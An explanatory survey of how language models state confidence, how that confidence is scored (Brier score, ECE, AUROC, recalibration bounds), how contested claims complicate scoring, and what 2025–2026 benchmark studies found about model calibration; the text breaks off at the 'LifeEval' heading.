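# Whether language models can express calibrated uncertainty and contested knowledge

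## What it means for a language model to state its uncertainty

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer can ask the assistant how sure it is, and it will reply with a number or phrase such as "90%", "fairly sure" or "probably". This reply is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence or verbalized uncertainty.

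It is not obvious that a language model's statement of uncertainty means anything, and unprompted, assistants have often expressed no doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review showed chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. The version of ChatGPT tested was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

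### From next-token probabilities to an assistant

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result, called a base model, continues documents. If a user enters a question, the model may well continue with more questions instead of an answer, because its training text includes many exam papers.

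Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, and on responses that people, other models or automatic checks have rated, so that highly rated responses become more probable. In a base model, a probability of 0.6 for a token estimates how often that token follows text of that kind. After post-training, the probability also reflects what earned high ratings, and a confident tone may have helped earn them.

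### Token probability, answer agreement and stated confidence

Take the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The answer is 1869. (The figures that follow are invented.)

Suppose the model writes 1869 as two tokens, "186" and "9". It gives the first a probability of 0.9 and, with the first in place, gives the second 0.7. The token probability of the answer is the product, 0.63. In general, for an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

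P(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

This is the probability of one exact string. "1869", "In 1869" and "It opened in November 1869" are different strings with the same answer, and the probability is split among them, so a wordy answer can have a tiny probability even if the model never gives a different date. The figure can also be too high. Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and once the reasoning has arrived at 1869, the final tokens have a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor.

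Another measure, answer agreement, comes from asking the model the same question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and grouping the answers by meaning. If nine answers are 1869 and one is 1859, the year the digging began, answer agreement is 90%. Differences in wording no longer matter, but the procedure takes ten times as much computation, and the model may give the same wrong answer all ten times if the training text repeats that mistake often enough.

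Finally, suppose we ask the model how sure it is and it writes "95%". That answer is also made of tokens, drawn from a distribution in which "90" and "99" had some probability too. Nothing in the way the model generates text forces the answer to match either 0.63 or nine out of ten, though it may match if training has tied them together. Ulmer and colleagues point out that such a statement can either put into words an estimate computed by a separate method, such as the 90% agreement, or be an estimate that the model makes and reports in a single step. Ordinary users who ask an assistant how sure it is normally get the second kind.

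### Calibration and belief

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. In symbols, P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. The same test applies to token probabilities and to answer agreement.

Calibration is a property of a model's answers over many questions. One wrong answer given at 70% confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. Users also want more than calibration. A model that gets 60% of quiz questions right and outputs "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Researchers have separate measures for how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

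As a working definition, a model's belief is whatever internal state explains its answers across contexts. Suppose a model says the Suez Canal opened in 1869 when asked directly, rejects 1879 when a user suggests it, and correctly works out that the canal opened 45 years before the Panama Canal. A single state plausibly explains all three answers, and that state would be the model's belief that the canal opened in 1869. A date that the model gives under only one phrasing of the question doesn't count as a belief. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether models have beliefs in any richer sense, but the working definition is enough to distinguish two kinds of failure. The model's stated confidence may misreport the state behind its answer, or it may report that state accurately when the state itself is mistaken.

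### Four claims at 50%

Suppose an assistant outputs "50%" for each of four claims.

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. Nobody can give a better estimate, and no amount of reading would change it.

Suppose a language model assigns a 50% probability to the claim that a village council voted in 1953 to close the local school. The minutes are in a county archive, but they weren't in the model's training data. The 50% reflects the model's lack of information, and a clerk who checked the minutes could replace it with 0% or 100%.

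Suppose the only evidence on whether a plant extract shortens migraines is one trial of forty patients with a faintly positive result. A language model that has learned everything known about the question may still have no better estimate than 50%, and neither would a neurologist. A large second trial would change that estimate a lot.

Economists have studied for decades, with plenty of data, whether moderate rises in the minimum wage cost jobs. They still disagree, partly over which methods to trust. If half of them gave the claim that such rises cost jobs a 90% probability and half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%, which none of them believes. Another study might barely change that average, because each camp would judge the study by its own standards.

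Machine learning has a standard distinction that covers some of this. Ulmer and colleagues describe data uncertainty, which comes from randomness, noise or ambiguity that nobody can resolve, and model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best model and which more training data can usually reduce. The coin is a case of data uncertainty, and the village council is a case of model uncertainty. The other two claims fit neither category well. More text about the extract wouldn't help, since the trials don't exist, but whether it works is hardly a matter of chance. Ulmer and colleagues also note that attempts to separate the two kinds in practice are often unreliable.

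Does the difference matter? Someone who has to take or refuse an even-money bet on each claim tonight, with no chance to find out more, can treat all four alike. A Bayesian, for whom probabilities are degrees of belief, will add that the differences do show up eventually, in how far each number moves when new evidence comes in. That's true, but a listener who gets only "50%" never receives that part. And most people who consult an assistant are not betting tonight. They may be deciding whether to look the matter up or to wait for a better study, and for that they need to know which sort of 50% they have been handed. (Logicians and statisticians have built formal systems that record ignorance and conflict separately from probability.)

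The subject divides into two problems. One is whether a model's stated probabilities are right on average, which a researcher can check against an answer key. The other is whether the model can convey that a claim rests on very little evidence, or that informed people dispute it. Solving the first does not solve the second, because a perfectly calibrated model could output 50% for all four claims and say nothing more about them. The second is also harder to test, because a claim about the minimum wage has no answer key. An evaluator has to compare the model's output with the state of the literature or the spread of expert opinion, and someone has to establish those first.

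### Early history

The earliest research was on calibration. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty from 2022 onward, and none earlier. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Its confidence stayed moderately well calibrated when the type of question changed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models could judge fairly well whether their own proposed answers were true, if the questions were suitably formatted. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence a post-trained assistant wrote out was often better calibrated than its token probabilities. All of these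 models are long obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their assistants should behave, and both cover confidence and contested questions. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

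In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat calibration as part of honesty. They want Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. They also want it to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement is that Claude's confidence fit the evidence, and the second is that its wording fit its confidence. A model could meet either requirement without meeting the other. The second also presupposes an inner state of roughly the kind that the working definition of belief describes.

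Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give balanced information on political and social topics, and to offer several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This is partly because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could make a whole society's opinions more uniform. But they also count "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a breach of honesty, which they call epistemic cowardice, and they want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. How Claude should answer therefore depends heavily on whether consensus on a given question is in fact lacking, which they leave Claude to judge.

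OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition), contains a guideline headed "Express uncertainty". As a rule of thumb, the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and be more explicit when the stakes are higher. By default it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and "avoid quantifying its uncertainty" unless a user or developer asks for numbers, so it would not normally give the percentages that much of the research studies.

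OpenAI's guidance includes two examples about MD5 hashes, which are 32-character fingerprints of a text that are easy for software to compute but practically impossible to guess. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so OpenAI wants the assistant to give it outright and counts adding "if I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI counts a wrong hash introduced by "I believe" as a violation, but a milder one than a wrong hash with no qualification.

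OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when to hedge. That also depends on the value of each outcome. If we assign them invented values of 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2, and p is the probability that the answer is right, a confident answer is worth p − 2(1 − p) on average and a hedged one 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p). Hedging is better than answering confidently when p is below about 0.88, and better than not answering when p is above about 0.38. A heavier penalty for confident errors, as with a drug dose, raises the upper threshold. Whatever the values, the policy works only if the model has access to a p that tracks how often it is right.

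OpenAI covers contested questions under a different heading, "Assume an objective point of view". For factual questions, it wants the assistant to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as with a popular remedy that has done badly in trials, and the passage has no rule for that case. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should just say yes.

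In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the passage on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, but the passage on objectivity is not. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context alone may shift a guideline, whereas only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. A user's casual tone could therefore justify fewer hedges, as long as the answer doesn't mislead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

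OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance using 596 short test conversations that covered the text-only parts of the document, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking, then a new model, in 87%. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they provide little evidence about calibration. A grader that reads one response at a time can check whether it contains a hedge, but checking whether answers with that hedge are wrong as often as it implies requires scoring many such answers.

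## How stated confidence is scored

Researchers score stated confidence by asking a model many questions with known answers. For each answer, they record the model's stated confidence pᵢ, from 0 to 1, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The usual measures are all computed from these pairs, but they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four measures

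The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome over n answers:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. An answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

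q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. Not every sensible-looking score works this way. If we used the plain difference |p − y| instead of its square, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so exaggeration would pay.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use random guessing as a baseline. On four-option questions, a model that guesses and reports 25% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A model that scores worse would have done better to guess and admit it.

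The signed calibration gap leaves out the square:

gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The confidence gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means the model is overconfident on average. Because opposite errors cancel, a model that is overconfident about history and underconfident about arithmetic can have a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling by first sorting answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width:

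ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are their accuracy and average confidence. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 81% confidence in fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 89% in another fifty, of which 40 are right. With ten bins, all hundred answers fall between 80% and 90%, where confidence and accuracy both average 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.09. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 for one method with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same 842 questions.

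AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", depends only on the order of the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For R right answers and W wrong ones,

AUROC = (1/RW) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where i runs over the right answers, j runs over the wrong ones, and s is 1 if pᵢ > pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Halving every confidence would ruin a calibrated model's calibration and leave its AUROC exactly where it was.

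### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A states 80% confidence on every question. B states 100% confidence on 70 questions and gets them all right. It states 60% confidence on the other 30 and gets 10 right.

A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. B is right on only a third of its 60% answers, so its ECE is 0.3 × |0.333 − 0.6| = 0.08. But B has the better (lower) Brier score. A's is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and B's is 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.088, because its 70 certain answers are all right and add nothing to the score. A's confidences are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,400 of them and ties in 200. Counting each tie as half, B's AUROC is 1,500/1,600, or about 0.94.

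A. H. Murphy published a formula in 1973, in a journal of meteorology, that shows where the difference in Brier scores comes from. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, apply it to language models:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_b/n)(conf_b − acc_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b/n)(acc_b − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

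Here ȳ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is high when some bins are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right. The formula is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the three terms combined differed from the actual Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006.

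| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.08 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.021 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.093 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.94 |

B is more useful to someone with time to check 30 answers, because checking its 60% answers would catch all 20 errors. A's stated confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check, and 30 picked at random would contain about six errors. But A is more useful to someone who only needs to estimate the total number of errors, because B's average confidence of 88% implies 12 errors when there are 20.

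Alves and Vermeersch found a similar contrast in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. Its stated probabilities of being right had an ECE of 0.07, but it used only eight different values across more than 10,000 answers, and the AUROC was 0.57. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. The Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.16, because the classifier's poor reliability offset its high resolution.

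### How accuracy gets into the score

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across models. A model C that gets 95 of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence every time has a Brier score of 0.0475, a little over half of B's. C's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and C scores better than B only because it gets more questions right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the effect for a model that gives the same confidence q to everything and has accuracy a:

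Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model always states the same confidence q, and q is above one half, its Brier score improves as its accuracy a rises. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which is |a − q|, also improves until a reaches q. Two models that both state 90% confidence every time express confidence in the same way, but if one gets 60% right and the other 85%, their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.13 and their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.05.

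Yang and colleagues therefore recompute the scores at equal accuracy, for example by giving extra weight to the stronger model's errors. When they compared small and large open models this way, the ranking reversed in up to 53% of cases, depending on the method. But if we reweight model A from 80% accuracy to 60%, its constant 80% confidence looks 20 points too high, even though A was perfectly calibrated on the answers it gave. The raw scores are therefore the right ones for a user deciding whether to believe a particular model's "90%". Adjusted scores help researchers test whether a stronger model's confidence is better in some way that its accuracy doesn't explain.

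### What recalibration can repair

If a model's 90% answers are right 70% of the time, a developer can relabel them as 70%. Recalibration does this systematically by fitting a function on questions with known answers, then applying it to the model's later confidences. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves some limits on what recalibration can achieve and tests eleven open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The models are small and none is recent, but the proofs don't depend on the model.

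One proof concerns strictly increasing functions of confidence. These keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. They also cannot help a user who accepts answers above a threshold and checks the rest, because for every threshold on the old scale there is one on the new scale that accepts the same answers. Relabelling B's 60% as 33% would cut its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.067, but no such relabelling can help A. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, recalibration cut the classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, but the Brier score of stated confidence stayed at 0.15.

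The proof assumes that the function is strictly increasing and depends only on the stated confidence. Isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a step function, isn't strictly increasing because it merges neighbouring confidence levels. In Shen's data, it reduced about 20 distinct levels to 5 on average. A function that also used the question's topic could reorder the answers, which could make the ranking better or worse.

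Temperature scaling, another standard method, has a single adjustable number, T. It divides the log-odds of the confidence by T and converts the result back into a probability:

new p = σ(ln(p/(1 − p)) / T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. As T grows, every confidence moves toward 50%, but none crosses it. If all of a model's confidences are above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, its average confidence therefore stays above 50% for any T. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it must exceed 50% minus the accuracy.

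Small models can easily get fewer than half of four-option questions right, since guessing gets only a quarter. If such a model's confidence starts above one half, temperature scaling can't bring it below, so the ECE can't fall below one half minus the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model Shen tested, got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, which put this floor at 0.276, and the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, can push confidence below one half, and it reduced the ECE to 0.060. The AUROC was still 0.477, about chance, so the rescaled confidence was about right on average but didn't help find errors.

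A company that deploys a model may care less about calibration than about a guarantee, such as "at most 20% of the answers we accept unchecked are wrong". Shen shows how to get one from 200 questions with known answers. For a given threshold, count the n answers that clear it and the k of those that are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit for a proportion, then gives

R ≤ BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k),

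where R is the true error rate among accepted answers, BetaInv is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, and δ is the largest chance of failure that the company will tolerate. If 100 answers clear the threshold and none is wrong, the bound with δ = 0.05 is 3%. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results must divide δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, the bound rises to about 6%.

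Shen could certify a 20% error limit for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and a 10% limit for none. In two of the three, the threshold accepted over 93% of the answers, so the certificate depended mostly on the model's accuracy and very little on its confidence. The guarantee applies to accepted answers on average, not to each one. It also assumes that later questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the earlier 200. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge and reused them on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, one by 31 percentage points.

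### Claims without an answer key

Every formula so far requires an outcome y, and the claim about the minimum wage has none. Dixon (2026) observes in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that theories of calibration begin with a declared outcome. A contested claim may never get one. Economists might eventually agree on the minimum wage, or they might decide the claim was too vague to be true or false.

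Evaluators often treat the majority label from human annotators as the correct answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this can penalize a predictor for accurately reporting how divided people are. They used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They considered an ideal predictor that outputs the exact share of people who chose each label. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence averages only about 75% because people disagree. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

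A bad score on disputed items is therefore hard to interpret. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which concerns automated scoring in education, reports that the stated confidence of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had an AUROC of 0.88 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.62 where they split two to one. The lower AUROC could mean either that the model's confidence was less informative on hard cases or that the majority was wrong more often.

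Baan and colleagues propose scoring a model against the whole distribution of human labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues make the same proposal in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). In an artificial example, they used temperature scaling to recalibrate a classifier to majority labels. Its ECE against those labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its ECE against labels drawn from the full distribution rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. The distribution is a reasonable target if people's judgments largely settle the question, as with the ordinary meaning of a sentence. It is less suitable for questions such as whether a policy costs jobs, because the answer doesn't depend on how many people believe it does.

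### Three substitutes for an outcome

The share of experts who accept a claim can be far from the probability that it is true. Suppose 14 experts vote independently on a yes-or-no claim, each has a 70% chance of being right, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)ᵈ), where d is the winning margin. For an 8–6 split, this probability is 84.5%, although only 57% of the experts are in the majority. Real experts read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower, but there is no reason to expect it to equal 57%.

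A majority vote for a claim can even be evidence against it. In an example from *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), two answers, A and B, are initially equally likely. A clue pointing to A reaches 80% of people if A is true and 70% if B is true. For anyone who receives the clue, the probability of A is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, so they vote for A. If B is true, 70% of people therefore vote for A. An observer who knew how the clue spread and saw a 70% vote for A in a large group should conclude that the answer is B. In *Express Your Doubts* (2025), Wagner and Abend use a similar gap between what people say and what is true to argue that researchers should ask models for explicit probabilities instead of using token probabilities.

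Many medical organisations grade evidence with a system called GRADE. As Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues explain in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a grade expresses confidence that an estimate is close to the true effect, and so will stay stable as new studies come in. This is different from the probability that a claim is true. Excellent trials showing that a plant extract does nothing for migraines could earn a high grade, and they would make the claim that it works very improbable. To test how well grades predict stability, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, examined how estimates from 160 bodies of evidence changed as later studies were added. The grades separated stable from unstable estimates only slightly better than chance, with a concordance index (read like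 an AUROC) of 0.56 to 0.58.

An evaluator can record a model's confidence in a contested claim now and score it once the dispute is resolved. But disputes don't end at random. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of 100 contested claims, exactly half of which are true. Ten years later experts have settled 40 of them, and 30 of those were true. The model looks badly underconfident, but only 20 of the 60 open claims are true, so its 50% was right overall. This could easily happen if a striking positive result settles a question faster than a string of null results. The evaluator is also scoring the model against what experts will believe in ten years, which may still be wrong, and by then nobody will be using the model.

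A researcher can still ask the model separately about substitutes for the claim's truth, such as what share of labour economists accept the claim, what grade the review panel gave the evidence, or how likely the current trial is to report a benefit. The researcher can then score the answers against a survey, the published review and the trial's results. These scores don't cover the model's probability that the claim itself is true, which could be badly wrong even if the model does well on all three questions.

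## How closely current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Two 2026 studies of models' stated confidence appear to reach opposite conclusions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and concluded that models, like people, are overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues (2026) found that the best models on their test, ConfidenceBench, had Brier scores as good as a human volunteer's, and that the top-ranked model tended to be underconfident.

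Michael's group tested models from 2024 and 2025. ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, includes models up to the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generations. Neither included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026.

### ConfidenceBench

Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote 200 four-option questions, 50 of each of four kinds, and kept them private to keep them out of training data. The spatial questions require tracking objects, such as working out where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. The mathematics questions have several steps, and a rounding error at any step leads to a plausible wrong option. The answer to a word-lookup question might be the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The "unknowable" questions concern facts like the colour of a particular kiosk in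 Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The researchers asked each model for an answer and a whole-number probability, explaining that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models each answered the full set three times. When a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers recorded a random option at 25% confidence.

The fourth column of the table below gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. That score equals ȳ(1 − ȳ), the uncertainty term of Murphy's formula.

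| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
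| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
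| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but that comparison is a little unfair to them. A random guesser can predict that it will be wrong three times in four, but a model that gets about 60% right has the harder task of identifying which 60%. The fourth column gives a fairer baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it, so their stated confidence was of some use. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly short. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the study, did much worse. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its high-confidence answers to the spatial and word-lookup questions were often wrong.

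The two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are tied on the Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly and would have had the better score if each model had stated a constant confidence across all questions. Opus 4.6 made up the difference because its stated confidence was more informative.

The three GPT-5 rows show the same model at different effort levels, which control how much it reasons before answering. Accuracy hardly changed between them. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort. The low-effort score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, so this is modest evidence that some reasoning helps.

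ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score in every family. The effect of size isn't overwhelming, though, as GPT-5 Mini and Nano both did better than the full GPT-5 at low effort. Nano may also have benefited from the scoring. It failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, and each failure counted as an honest guess, which may have spared it some confident errors.

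On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The answer options probably gave something away, since some colours are more common for kiosks than others, and a person who invents three wrong options tends to leave a pattern. If so, a better-calibrated model would have stated more than 25%. But the prompt had specified which number to give for a guess, so the models may simply have been following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the framing of the prompt may partly explain the numbers.

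The human baseline is weak because it comes from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and a minute for each. Another person might have done far better or far worse, so the near-tie with the top two models is little evidence of how people in general would compare. The volunteer's published figures are also inconsistent, since the accuracies for the four kinds of question (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not the published 70.5%.

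### A preregistered study of older models

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, then tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Four sets have ordinary right and wrong answers: true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), SAT reading questions, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In the fifth, HaluEval, the model reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and states how likely the answer is to be right. About half of these answers are deliberately false. They created the sixth set, LifeEval, themselves.

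The results for four of the models are below, with average confidence first and accuracy second, in percent.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95 / 98 | 83 / 98 | 92 / 97 | 92 / 97 |
| SAT reading | 93 / 99 | 76 / 98 | 83 / 99 | 79 / 93 |
| BoolQ | 99 / 85 | 83 / 86 | 92 / 84 | 93 / 85 |
| LSAT logic | 98 / 97 | 82 / 97 | 71 / 45 | 86 / 36 |
| HaluEval | 60 / 52 | 54 / 52 | 96 / 52 | 76 / 52 |
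| LifeEval | 53 / 54 | 54 / 54 | 50 / 54 | 60 / 55 |

All the models except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, were underconfident on the easy science and reading questions. On the logic puzzles, seven models got between 29% and 45% right, with average confidence between 64% and 90%. The other four got at least 95% right, and none of them was more than about four points overconfident. The difficulty of a question therefore depends on the model, and models were overconfident mostly on questions that were hard for them.

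This makes the headline gap of nine points hard to generalise. It is an average over a particular mix of tests, and a study using only SciQ and SAT passages would have found models underconfident. The gap also doesn't hold for every model. OpenAI's o3 was never more than two points overconfident on any of the six tests, and was 22 points underconfident on the SAT.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from the tests. The researchers left out the passages that originally came with BoolQ's questions, so some of the "errors" may come from questions that are ambiguous without them. This may be why models as different as GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all got 84% to 86% right. The HaluEval prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and instructed the model not to change it, which may partly explain Claude Sonnet 4's 96% confidence in answers that were wrong half the time.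 The researchers also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230 logic puzzles.

### LifeEval

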